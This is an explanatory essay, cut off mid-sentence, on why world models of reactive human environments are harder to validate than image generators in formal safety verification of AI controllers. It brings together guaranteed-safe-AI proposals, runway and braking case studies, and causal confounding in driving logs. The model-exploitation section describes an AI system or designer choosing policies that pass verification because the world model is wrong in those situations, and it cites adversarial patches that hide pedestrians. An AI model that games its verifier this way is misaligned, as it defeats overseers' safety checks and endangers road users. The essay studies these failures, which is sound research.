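# Why world models of reactive and adversarial environments are harder to trust than image generators in safety verification

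## What do a perception generator and a safety world model each describe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves acceptably in every situation that a stated model allows. Engineers have applied it for decades to microprocessors and small critical programs. More recently, researchers have applied it to controllers in which a neural network reads a camera image, and some AI safety researchers now want to apply it to powerful AI systems that act among people. Verifying a camera-based controller requires a mathematical model of the camera, called a generator. This is a trained network that turns the state of the system and a few random numbers into a plausible sensor image. Verifying an AI system that acts among people requires a mathematical model of its surroundings, called a world model. This model, written by hand or learned from data, describes what happens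 next given the current situation and the AI's action.

A vehicle whose only sensor is a forward camera drives down a street used by pedestrians and cyclists, with vans parked along both kerbs. Ten times a second, a rule called the policy turns what the camera has recorded into a steering angle and a braking force. Engineers usually call the policy a controller when it steers a physical system. The specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. It might be absolute (the vehicle never touches a person) or probabilistic (the chance of touching a person in an hour of driving stays below some figure). The verifier is the procedure that checks the policy against the specification. A successful check produces a certificate, which other people can check for themselves.

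A verifier works on equations and programs and cannot observe the street itself, so its proof is conditional. It proves that the policy meets the specification if events unfold in one of the ways the model allows. If they unfold in some other way, a pedestrian can be hurt even though the proof is valid. Advocates of the approach accept this limit. Nora Ammann, who defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, grants that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly.

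### From the image to the street

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the whole loop of such a vehicle in four lines:

- Sensing: o = g(s, e), with e drawn at random from an environment E
- Perception: ŝ = h(o)
- Control policy: u = π(ŝ)
- Dynamics: s′ = f(s, u)

Here s is the true state, for example the vehicle's position, heading and speed. The variable e covers whatever changes the image without changing the state, such as low sun or wet asphalt. The sensor turns s and e into an image o, a perception network h estimates the state from the image, the policy π picks an action u, and the dynamics f give the next state s′.

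The engineer controls h and π, which are software. The other two lines describe the world. Nobody can write down g, the rule that turns a street into an array of pixels, so a generator is used to approximate it. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network o = G(s, z), where z is a short list of latent variables, random inputs that represent visual variation. They then joined the generator to the controller, so that the combined network took a state and latent variables as input and produced an action. A verifier can search the small space of states and latent variables, but not the space of all possible images. Their example was an aircraft taxiing along a runway, and a separate formula, s′ = f(s, a), gave the aircraft's motion based on its speed and wheelbase. The resulting guarantee covers only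 the images that the generator can produce.

A generator therefore describes only what the camera might show, given where the vehicle is. G has no term for the vehicle's action or for any future time. In the equations of Peper and colleagues, too, the visual randomness e, such as the position of the sun, comes from the same distribution whatever the vehicle does.

A world model has to specify f. For a lone vehicle on an empty road, f only has to describe mechanics. If the state includes a pedestrian, f must also describe how she responds to the vehicle. She may step out if it slows. If it keeps its speed, she may wait, or misjudge the gap and step out anyway. An environment is reactive if its later behaviour depends on what the AI does. It is adversarial if it contains agents who choose their behaviour to make the AI fail, such as someone who steps into the road on purpose to force an emergency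 stop.

The simplest formal version is a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each next state, given the present state and the action a. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use a more general one. Their world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

which assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. If the modeller knows the odds, the set has one member. If not, it has many, and the verifier must check the policy against all of them. Listing possible behaviours in this way, without saying how likely each one is, goes by the name of nondeterminism, and the paper suggests it for modelling people. The O in the formula matters as well. On this definition the camera is part of the world, so a generator would be one component of a world model, and the component that involves no one's reactions.

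The vehicle never sees the true state, so many definitions use the history of observations and actions instead. For example, if a cyclist passed behind a van two seconds ago, the current image may be identical to that of an empty street, and only the history distinguishes the two cases. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that two histories can be equivalent for predicting how well a task will go and still differ in the one fact needed to tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

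The term "world model" has other senses. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings in their minds, and finds no consensus today on what the term covers. But it says a useful model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, not just which observations tend to occur together. Most AI research puts the model inside the agent, which uses it as a simulator for planning, whereas the safety proposals keep it outside the agent, alongside the verifier, where people can inspect it.

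### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that share an architecture. An AI system, which may be an uninterpretable neural network, proposes an action or a whole policy. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the proposal meets the specification, and only proposals that pass are carried out. After deployment, a monitor compares observations with the world model and switches to a simpler backup system if they don't match.

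The formal definition of a guaranteed safe system includes a world model because harm depends on what happens after the system acts. Without a world model, a verifier can establish only relations between inputs and outputs, such as "if the image contains a person within ten metres, the braking command is at maximum". Whether full braking at ten metres avoids harming the person depends on the tyres, the road and what the person does next. The definition also requires a specification and a verifier. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, and should err on the side of including too much where that is feasible.

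This condition is demanding for an autonomous vehicle. The model has to include the pedestrian ahead and also the driver behind, who may run into the vehicle if it stops sharply. It also has to include slower effects. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that road tests alone cannot establish safety, and point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so a failure rate measured earlier would no longer hold. A world model fitted before that change would also become inaccurate. The model can leave out whatever has no bearing on the specification, such as the colour of the vans, unless colour affects how the camera system identifies them.

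The paper ranks ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a learned system that generates probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed.
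- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model again, but now because the specification holds in every possible world.

One system can mix levels. According to the paper, its engineered parts will likely have rigorous models and its social surroundings weaker ones. The vehicle might have a level 4 model of its brakes and a level 2 model of the people on the pavement. A certificate that no one gets hit would depend on both models, so it could be no more trustworthy than the model of the people.

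The proponents differ somewhat over whether such a street is a suitable case. Dalrymple and colleagues list autonomous driving among their worked examples, with a world model that covers other road users' behaviour and human preferences and objectives, some of it learned from data. Ammann, a co-author of that paper, considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their actions. Traffic flow across a city might meet her criterion, but the behaviour of one pedestrian between two vans would not.

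The agenda has had institutional backing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, though it notes that they remain hard to build. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would change course because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that it no longer needed to build specialised systems to do the proving. By May 2026, Ammann judged in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI had become less likely, and she gave cybersecurity as the initial focus. She also observes that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly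 on the specifications and the assumptions around them; making proofs easier to produce does not make the world model accurate.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a clear example of this. If someone declares an environment's rules symbolically and a program reproduces them exactly, planning with the program adds no error of its own. Any remaining error comes from the declared rules or from converting raw perception into symbols. This works well for a board game, but pedestrians don't follow a known set of rules, so any rules declared for the pedestrian are a guess.

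### False alarms and false certificates

A model is adequate for a given certificate if what the verifier established in the model also holds in reality. This differs from predictive accuracy, as Zou (2026) illustrates with the example of visibility in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions, but a safety case requires knowing what happens to a specific vehicle when visibility gets worse. A model can also be right almost all the time and still fail on the rare event that the specification is about.

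Let R(s, a) be the set of outcomes that can really follow action a in state s, and let M(s, a) be the set of outcomes the model lists. The model is a sound overapproximation if M(s, a) contains all of R(s, a) for every state and action. Any policy that never reaches a collision in such a model never reaches one on the street, because the verifier has checked every course of events that can really happen. The model can be vague and still be sound. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees, which is correct as long as the temperature stays below 50.

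The drawback is that M may include events that cannot happen. Suppose the model lets a pedestrian move five metres sideways in a tenth of a second. The verifier will find collisions that no human being could cause, and will raise a false alarm by rejecting a policy that is in fact safe. The method of Katz and colleagues can also raise false alarms. They divided the state space into cells and marked a cell as possibly unsafe if any cell that might follow it was possibly unsafe. Because their lists of following cells could include some that would never follow, a marked cell might still be safe, but an unmarked cell was guaranteed to be safe, relative to the generator and the motion formula.

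An omission is a real behaviour that the model leaves out, so it is in R but not in M. Suppose the model contains no child who runs out from between parked vans. The verifier never examines that case and may falsely certify a policy that passes the vans at 50 kilometres an hour. Not every omission leads to a false certificate, since a policy that crawls past the vans is safe whether or not the child is in the model. A model with probabilities can also lead to a false certificate if it includes an event but makes it a thousand times rarer than it is.

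In practice, a false certificate is much harder to detect than a false alarm, because it provides no counterexample for an engineer to inspect. When a false alarm shows a pedestrian leaping five metres sideways, the engineer can see that people don't do this and tighten the model. Enlarging M until it omits nothing would guard against false certificates, but if pedestrians in the model may do anything, only a parked vehicle can be certified. Perhaps the main dispute about the agenda is whether a model can be broad enough to avoid dangerous omissions and still narrow enough to be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took part in the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper took shape and turned down co-authorship, replied to Ammann's post by calling the claim that informative sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". Ammann answers that many valuable domains, including electrical grids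 and supply chains, are understood well enough, and that AI will help people build the models.

Researchers can at least quantify how adequate a perception model is. Peper and colleagues estimate from data how often the perception network makes each error, with intervals wide enough to contain the true distribution at a chosen confidence level. Verification then bounds the probability of failure in the worst case those intervals allow. A separate validation step uses fresh data from the place of deployment to compute the probability that the intervals still contain the true error rates there. The result is a nested statement that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. However, this method covers uncertainty only in the first two lines of their loop. They assume that the dynamics f are known and deterministic, but the pedestrian's reaction would have to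 be modeled in f.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the policy is safe over the n steps that the certificate covers (its horizon), then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, that probability is at least about 90 per cent over a thousand steps, which is 100 seconds of driving.

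The weak point is the error rate ε. Engineers might estimate it by comparing the model with recordings of ordinary driving, which would give the error rate for situations that arise in ordinary driving. The formula needs the error rate along the path that the certified policy takes, which depends on the policy. If a designer or an AI system searches through many candidate policies for one that the verifier will accept, candidates that mostly encounter situations where the model leaves out people's dangerous reactions have an advantage over those that mostly encounter situations where the model is right. Wang and colleagues note that optimization with learned world models can generally favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Choosing behaviour that does well in the model because the model is wrong there is called model exploitation.

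A vehicle under certification may be able to steer itself into situations left out of the model used to verify its safety. Image generators are partly exposed to this problem, since the vehicle's movements determine which views the camera gets. But the vehicle cannot choose the weather, and an engineer can park it anywhere on the street and photograph what the camera sees. In contrast, the vehicle influences how people react with every action it takes, in situations that may never have occurred before.

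## How does generator-based verification work, and how is the generator checked?

The method began with the runway study by Katz and colleagues, and most later work keeps its structure. In the flight simulator X-Plane, a Cessna taxis at 5 metres a second down a runway at Grant County International Airport, with a camera on its right wing. A neural network takes each image and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle in degrees between its nose and the runway. A fixed rule converts the two estimates into a steering angle:

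φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 5 metres to one side of the centre line and pointing straight ahead should therefore steer 3.7 degrees back towards the line. The researchers wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line, and that it ends up near the centre line.

Existing tools could verify controllers that receive p and θ directly by cutting the input space into small boxes and checking every box. But this controller receives an image of 8 by 16 pixels, so its input has 128 dimensions, and cutting each dimension once would give 2¹²⁸ boxes. No one can say in advance which boxes contain pictures of a runway, either. Joining the generator to the controller produces a network with only four inputs: p, θ and two latent variables.

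### From images to reachable cells

To train the generator, the researchers placed the simulated aircraft at 10,000 random combinations of position and heading along a 200-metre stretch of the runway and recorded an image at each. They cropped the images, converted them to greyscale and shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels. The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learned to tell generated images from recorded ones. The latent variables had to account for whatever changes the image when p and θ stay the same. This was mainly the distance along the runway, which affects whether the camera sees a painted dash of the centre line or a gap between dashes. The researchers then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because most verification tools could handle only simple architectures.

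The verification had four steps:

1. The researchers divided the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network could produce, over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables.
3. The researchers put these extremes into the equations of motion, which gave a rectangle containing every possible next state. Any cell that overlapped the rectangle counted as a possible successor.
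4. They followed the successors from cell to cell to find out where the aircraft could end up.

In a cell about 5 metres from the centre line, with the nose pointing straight ahead, the network's estimate of p might range from 4 to 6 metres over all the images the generator can make there, while its heading estimate stays at zero. The steering angle would then range from about 3.0 to 4.4 degrees. At this speed and wheelbase, the nose turns by roughly the same number of degrees in the next second, so the verifier has to treat a band of headings five or six cells wide as possible.

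To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, the researchers worked backwards from the cells beyond its edges. They found every starting position on the runway safe if the heading error was reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near an edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn. To check that the aircraft reaches the middle, they worked forwards from all starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line. The set of cells that the aircraft might occupy shrank to a small region near the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds of taxiing. Once the set stops changing in this calculation, it never changes again, so the guarantee formally has no time limit. But at 5 metres a second, the aircraft leaves the recorded 200-metre stretch of runway within about 40 seconds, and beyond that the guarantee holds only for a runway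 that keeps looking like the recorded stretch.

### Measuring what the generator leaves out

Real images that the generator cannot make are omissions, and Katz and colleagues measured them with a recall metric. For each training image oᵢ, recorded in state sᵢ, they computed the distance to the nearest image that the generator could produce:

dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − G(sᵢ, z)‖

Turning a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Recall at a tolerance r is the share of training images whose distance dᵢ is at most r. The researchers solved this minimisation with the same kind of verification tool that bounded the steering, so a large distance means no closer image exists. An ordinary search could have reported a large distance because it missed a closer image.

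The researchers used the metric to compare two ways of training the smaller generator. One version learned to copy the larger generator's images. The other trained directly against the discriminator and suffered from mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN settles on a narrow group of images that fool the discriminator. This second version seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a certificate based on it would have omitted every view with a dash in the middle. The researchers could see the problem by eye and confirmed it with the metric, which gave clearly larger distances than for the copying version. They went on to use the copying version.

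The generator also made the opposite error. Early verification results showed that it often produced artefacts that no camera would record when a latent variable was near −1 or 1, the ends of its range. The researchers cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the square latent space, and recall did not get significantly worse. The repair seems reasonable, but they made it after seeing verification results, and it makes a certificate easier to obtain. Only the recall check guards against removing real images along with the artefacts.

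That check can detect images the generator fails to produce only if they are in the training data. All 10,000 training images came from one stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. If fog never appears in the data, a generator that cannot produce fog can still have perfect recall. A generator can also do well on its training images by memorising them, which is why later studies use images held out of training.

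Pixel distance is also only a rough guide to how the controller will behave. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two image models for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. One was also trained to make the controller act as it would on real images. The other had a slightly smaller image error, but it changed the controller's actions, which range from −1 to 1, by an average of 0.248, compared with 0.018 for the first.

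Tests of the taxiing controller on the same runway show how much a narrow set of images can miss. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, took images directly from the simulator, without a generator, at about a million grid points and computed the starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. The result depended critically on how far along the runway the aircraft started. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, followed up by varying the time of day and the cloud cover. From one starting state, 110 metres along, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because the network mistook a marking at the side for the centre line. At night the marking was too dark to cause the mistake, and the aircraft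 taxied safely. From another state, 190 metres along, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because the network could not detect the centre line. Clouds hardly mattered, because shrinking the image averages out most of their effect.

These failures don't refute the original proof. Katz and colleagues recorded a stretch that began about 300 metres along, so if the distances are comparable, their proof never covered these starting points. But even perfect recall on their training images could not have revealed the problem.

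### Tighter proofs and better images

Much of the later work has dealt with false alarms. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced them to two sources. First, the original method pairs every state in a cell with every steering angle possible in that cell, although each state can produce only some of those angles. Their remedy, composition, joins the equations of motion to the two networks, so each state is paired only with its own steering angles. Second, the original method rounds the reachable region up to whole cells after every step, and the excess accumulates. Their remedy for this, unrolling, chains several control steps into one large network and rounds only at the end. On the runway, the two remedies together reduced the final set of reachable cells from 661 to 240.

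Cai and colleagues also tested the method on a braking task, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and the controller has to brake in time. The state consists of the distance d and the speed v, divided into 10,000 cells. With the controller acting 20 times a second, analysis one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, even for a car that was barely moving and far from the obstacle, because rounding brought the car a whole cell closer at every step. By analysing three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found collisions in 3,463, and 3,868 remained undecided. When they slowed the controller to 5 actions a second, it collided from slightly more cells in simulation, but only 3.5 per cent of the cells remained undecided, so how easily a controller can be certified is evidently a poor guide to how safe it is.

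*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settles all 10,000 cells with the same generator by combining several kinds of analysis, including one that works backwards from a collision. It proves 6,536 cells safe and finds a collision in each of the other 3,464. In many of these 3,464 cells, no controller could have prevented a collision, because a car travelling at 30 metres a second in this model needs about 57 metres to stop under full braking. The computation took 1,043 hours on graphics processors.

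The same researchers then compared the generator's images with held-out simulator images. The generator scored only 0.449 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. It roughly matched the average brightness of the scene but lost the scene's structure. Its training images are unpublished, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it. Still, the most complete proof in this line of work applies to images that do not look much like the road.

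Akinwande and colleagues replaced the earlier GAN with a model whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. An engineer can therefore tell which conditions a certificate covers, whereas a range of ±0.8 on a GAN's latent variable corresponds to no particular physical condition. The new model scored 0.823 for similarity on colour images, against 0.489 for the earlier GAN. The researchers have used it to settle over 80 per cent of the cells in a colour version of the braking problem, and nearly all the remaining cells have yet to be analysed. The certificate covers any height of the sun, but not rain or dirt on the lens. The researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the model to the camera it replaces.

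Geng and colleagues removed the latent variables, so that each state yields exactly one image. On a braking task and three standard control problems, their images were closer to the simulator's than a GAN's, and the verifier's bounds on how safely each run went were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Part of the gain comes from leaving out variation, such as changes in lighting, so the certificate covers only one image of each situation.

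In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating what a generator must do to be adequate. They assume that every real image, in every state and environment, lies within some distance ε of an image the generator can make. They prove that if the verifier checks all images within ε of each generated image, and the equations of motion are correct, then safety in the model implies safety in reality. They also verify a random sample of starting states instead of the whole range. With 2,000 sampled states, they can guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of safety is at least the share verified as safe minus about three percentage points.

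They applied this to a taxiing aircraft, a simulated car, a drone and a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city, for which they labelled 400 real camera images by hand. To support their assumption, they searched for the generated image nearest to each test image and reported the average squared error, which fell as they added latent variables. But the theorem is about the worst image, and the average error can be very small even when a few images are far from anything the generator can make.

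Verification doesn't always require generating images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that puts statistical bounds on the perception network's error in different states, then verifies the control loop against any error within those bounds. The method needs no camera model, but it still needs images that represent where the system will operate.

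### Why light and skid marks are easier to model than people

Steering changes what the camera sees next, so the runway system is already a closed loop. But steering affects the image only by changing p and θ, and the equations for that are known. The rest of the picture, such as the light and the skid marks, varies passively, whatever the controller has done:

P(image | state, past actions) = P(image | state)

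This makes the generator's adequacy much easier to test. Katz and colleagues did not have to run their controller to collect images, and the images would remain valid for a different controller, including one retrained until it passed verification. If they had held back 3,000 images and found every one close enough to a generated image, they could have said with 95 per cent confidence that the generator misses fewer than about one in 1,000 images recorded in the same way. Because there are only two state variables, and the error rate would not depend on which controller was steering, they could also have repeated the test in whatever part of the runway the certified controller spends its time.

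Generator-based verification also doesn't require a model of how the light changes over time. Verifiers that use latent variables let these variables take a new value at every step, so in the model of Akinwande and colleagues the sun can jump from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. This can cause false alarms, but it covers every real sequence of lighting as long as the model includes every image possible in each state.

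The equation fails if the state leaves out something that the vehicle's own actions change. For example, hard braking tips a car's nose down and shifts the camera's view, even at the same distance and speed. Katz and colleagues also left the distance along the runway out of the state and let the latent variables account for it. Engineers know the mechanics in both cases, so they can add the missing variable to the state, but they then have a larger space to cover with images and cells.

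Conditions that are missing from the data are a more serious weakness. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an experimental Boeing taxiing system in about 4,000 simulated runs with varied weather and daylight. The system had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. One cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the picture on clear afternoons. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the system met the requirement in every failed case they retried, so the errors were all in perception and not in the motion or the steering rule.

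An aircraft's shadow moves with it, but the sun and the aircraft's heading determine where the shadow falls, so it is still passive once the state is known. Fog is passive in the same sense. An engineer who thinks of these conditions can record them, and changing the controller will not make the recordings out of date. Conditions that nobody thinks of may go unrecorded. The validation step of Peper and colleagues partly guards against this, since it lowers confidence in the certificate if perception errors differ in a new place.

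Deliberately altered scenes are harder to handle with this method, because whoever alters the scene may choose the alteration to defeat the perception network. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes physical patches designed to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras for many frames in a row. In physical tests, the patches reduced a detector's average confidence from 84.30 to 39.38 per cent. A generator trained on ordinary streets would omit such patterns, and excellent recall on ordinary images would not reveal the omission. However, the patch is in place before the vehicle arrives and does not change when the vehicle brakes. Engineers could add patches to the set of images, but the verifier might then correctly find that the controller is unsafe.

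The braking problem also depends on the vehicle ahead standing still. The equation for the distance, d′ = d − vΔt, has no term for another person's actions. If the stopped vehicle were replaced by a pedestrian, more photographs would improve the generator, but the equation would still be wrong.

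## Why can recorded behaviour mislead a model of how others react?

An engineer might replace that equation with a model learned from recordings of how people behave around vehicles. Such recordings are plentiful, and models trained on them forecast ordinary traffic well. But a certificate depends on how people will respond to one particular policy, which is harder to learn from recordings of other drivers. The recordings contain only the situations those drivers got into and the actions they took, and may not show why they took them. People may also behave differently once the new policy is on the road.

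### Situations that earlier drivers avoided

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study how to learn a policy from a fixed set of recordings, with no further trials. They write the probability that a policy π produces a given sequence τ of states and actions as

p_π(τ) = d₀(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here d₀ gives the probability of each starting situation, and T, the part that a world model has to learn, gives the probability of each next state. Recordings contain samples of T only from the states and actions that the recorded drivers' policy produced. If those drivers never took action a in state s, a log of any length has no example of what follows. A trained network will still predict the next state by extrapolating from other cases. The policy being certified may take that action in that state. Levine and colleagues call this mismatch distributional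 shift and count it among the central challenges of learning from fixed data.

Actions that are rare in the recorded data are nearly as troublesome as actions that are absent from it. Suppose human drivers squeeze into a very short gap once in 100,000 opportunities. A log of a million opportunities would then contain about ten cases. Even if all ten ended safely, they would be too few to rule out a collision rate of 25 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

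Driving logs also systematically omit bad outcomes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers and safety operators who record the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. A model trained on their logs learns what follows a dangerous moment only from cases that ended well. The paper tested for this bias by giving two leading driving world models, Vista and GEM, a dashcam view from shortly before the impact in real accidents. The models often generated a future without a collision.

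The researchers then trained their own model on ordinary driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes. It predicted collisions more faithfully and seldom produced false ones in routine driving. This fills part of the gap, but crashes are far more common in the training data than on the road, so how often the model generates them doesn't estimate the real collision rate, which a probabilistic certificate would need. The crash videos also show how people reacted to human drivers, who may not brake or merge the way the new policy does.

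World models for robots can be similarly optimistic. *MiraBench* (2026) changed a task so that the robot ought to fail and checked whether each model still predicted success. DreamDojo-2B did so in 60 per cent of clips, another model in 38 per cent, and Wan2.1-14B in none. The comparison used only about 30 clips per model and doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that such optimism is avoidable.

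### Watching a merge and forcing one

Even a log that covers every situation can give the wrong answer. Imagine a motorway on which a vehicle wants to merge into the gap in front of another car. Half of the following drivers are obliging and yield 95 per cent of the time when someone merges. The other half are stubborn and yield 15 per cent of the time. Human drivers can usually tell them apart from cues that the recording equipment misses, such as a nod or a glance. They merge in front of 90 per cent of the obliging drivers and only 10 per cent of the stubborn ones. For 2,000 following drivers, the numbers are:

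| Following drivers | Number | Human drivers merge | Of these, followers who yield | Followers who yield if a car merges in front of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging | 1,000 | 900 | 855 | 950 |
| Stubborn | 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 150 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 870 | 1,100 |

In the log, the following driver yields in 87 per cent of merges. When a car merges regardless of who is behind it, the following driver yields in only 55 per cent. If the specification says that the following driver may fail to yield in at most 15 per cent of merges, a verifier using a model fitted to the log would find a failure rate of 13 per cent and issue a certificate, even though the rate on the road would be 45 per cent.

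Testing the model on held-out data would not expose the error, because engineers would find the same 87 per cent in the part of the log they set aside. A longer log would only make them more confident in that figure. Held-out images were a fair test of the runway generator because the picture depends on where the aircraft is, not on why it went there. In the merging case, however, the reason for the merge carries information about the driver behind.

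The theory of causation distinguishes observing an action a from intervening to impose it, written do(a). Let k be the kind of driver behind and o the outcome. Then:

- Observing: P(o | a) = Σₖ P(o | k, a) P(k | a)
- Intervening: P(o | do(a)) = Σₖ P(o | k, a) P(k)

Both lines use the same driver responses, P(o | k, a), but weight them differently. Among recorded merges, 90 per cent of the followers are obliging, which gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87. Among all followers, half are obliging, which gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55. The driver's kind is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

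*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when a program ignores this distinction. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the records every opened box contains a prize. A program that imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is must pick at random. If it treats its own pick as though the expert had made it, it will predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They were mainly concerned with imitation, and they separate self-delusion from other problems that hidden factors cause in observational data. But the calculation applies directly to a planner that uses a log-trained model to predict what will happen if it merges, because the model treats the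 merge as evidence that the driver behind is willing to give way.

Another simulation used a gambling machine with five arms. One arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The program imitated an expert who usually pulled the best arm. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs shown when it treated its own earlier pulls as evidence of which arm was best. When it instead treated those pulls as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

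Ortega and colleagues stress that more data of the same kind does not help, even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and observations. Someone has to supply assumptions about the hidden factor. But they expect the problem to be negligible when the observations are informative enough to reveal that factor. If the vehicle's sensors recorded the same cues that human drivers use, the model could predict 95 per cent for one follower and 15 per cent for another, and both predictions would hold for a forced merge. The size of the error therefore depends on how much the recorded drivers knew that is missing from the log, which is hard to find out from the log itself.

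Without any such assumption, the log in the example supports only a range of yielding rates. Of the 2,000 followers, 870 yielded to a merge, and nobody merged in front of another 1,000. If none of those 1,000 would have yielded, the true rate for a car that always merges is 43.5 per cent. If all of them would have, it is 93.5 per cent. A cautious probabilistic model would have to include the whole range, and the verifier would then reject the policy. A nondeterministic model avoids the problem because both reactions appear in the log and the model doesn't use their frequencies. However, the verifier will then accept only merges that are safe even if the follower doesn't yield.

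### How driving researchers handle the difference

According to *INTERACT* (2026), most models that forecast road users' paths still do not account for the vehicle's own plan, so they cannot predict how others would react to it. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) gave the model the vehicle's future path as an additional input to try to answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

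Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that it is risky to plan with a model that conditions its predictions on the robot's plan. They simulated a human-driven car and a robot car, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human was driving at 8 metres a second and the robot at 5, but the robot planned to accelerate hard and go first. When both cars behave like human drivers, the slower one accelerates like this only if the other is already giving way. The model therefore predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers simulated the robot carrying out its plan whether or not the human was giving way, the human sometimes did not yield, and humans who did yield began braking much later than predicted.

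Tang and colleagues add that the misleading kind of model will always score higher than one that predicts the effect of an intervention if accuracy on recorded data is the only test, because the recorded drivers were reacting to each other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) likewise argues that predicting well is not enough for safe planning.

Tang and colleagues also measure whether a model's predictions for the next moment depend on what the vehicle plans to do later. These predictions should not, since nobody else on the road has seen the plan. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) build this restriction into Waymo's *MotionLM*, which generates everyone's movements in half-second steps and lets each road user react only to what has already happened. They acknowledge that observational data cannot in general reveal the effects of interventions, but say the model forecasts very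 well in practice.

The restriction stops the model from using the vehicle's future as a clue, but it would not fix the merging example, because there the cue comes before the merge and the yielding comes after it. A model that works strictly forward in time would still learn 87 per cent.

### When people adjust to the policy

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, raised a problem that remains even if the model is exactly right about the present. Governments at the time evaluated policies with equations fitted to past data, of the form

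yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, b, εₜ)

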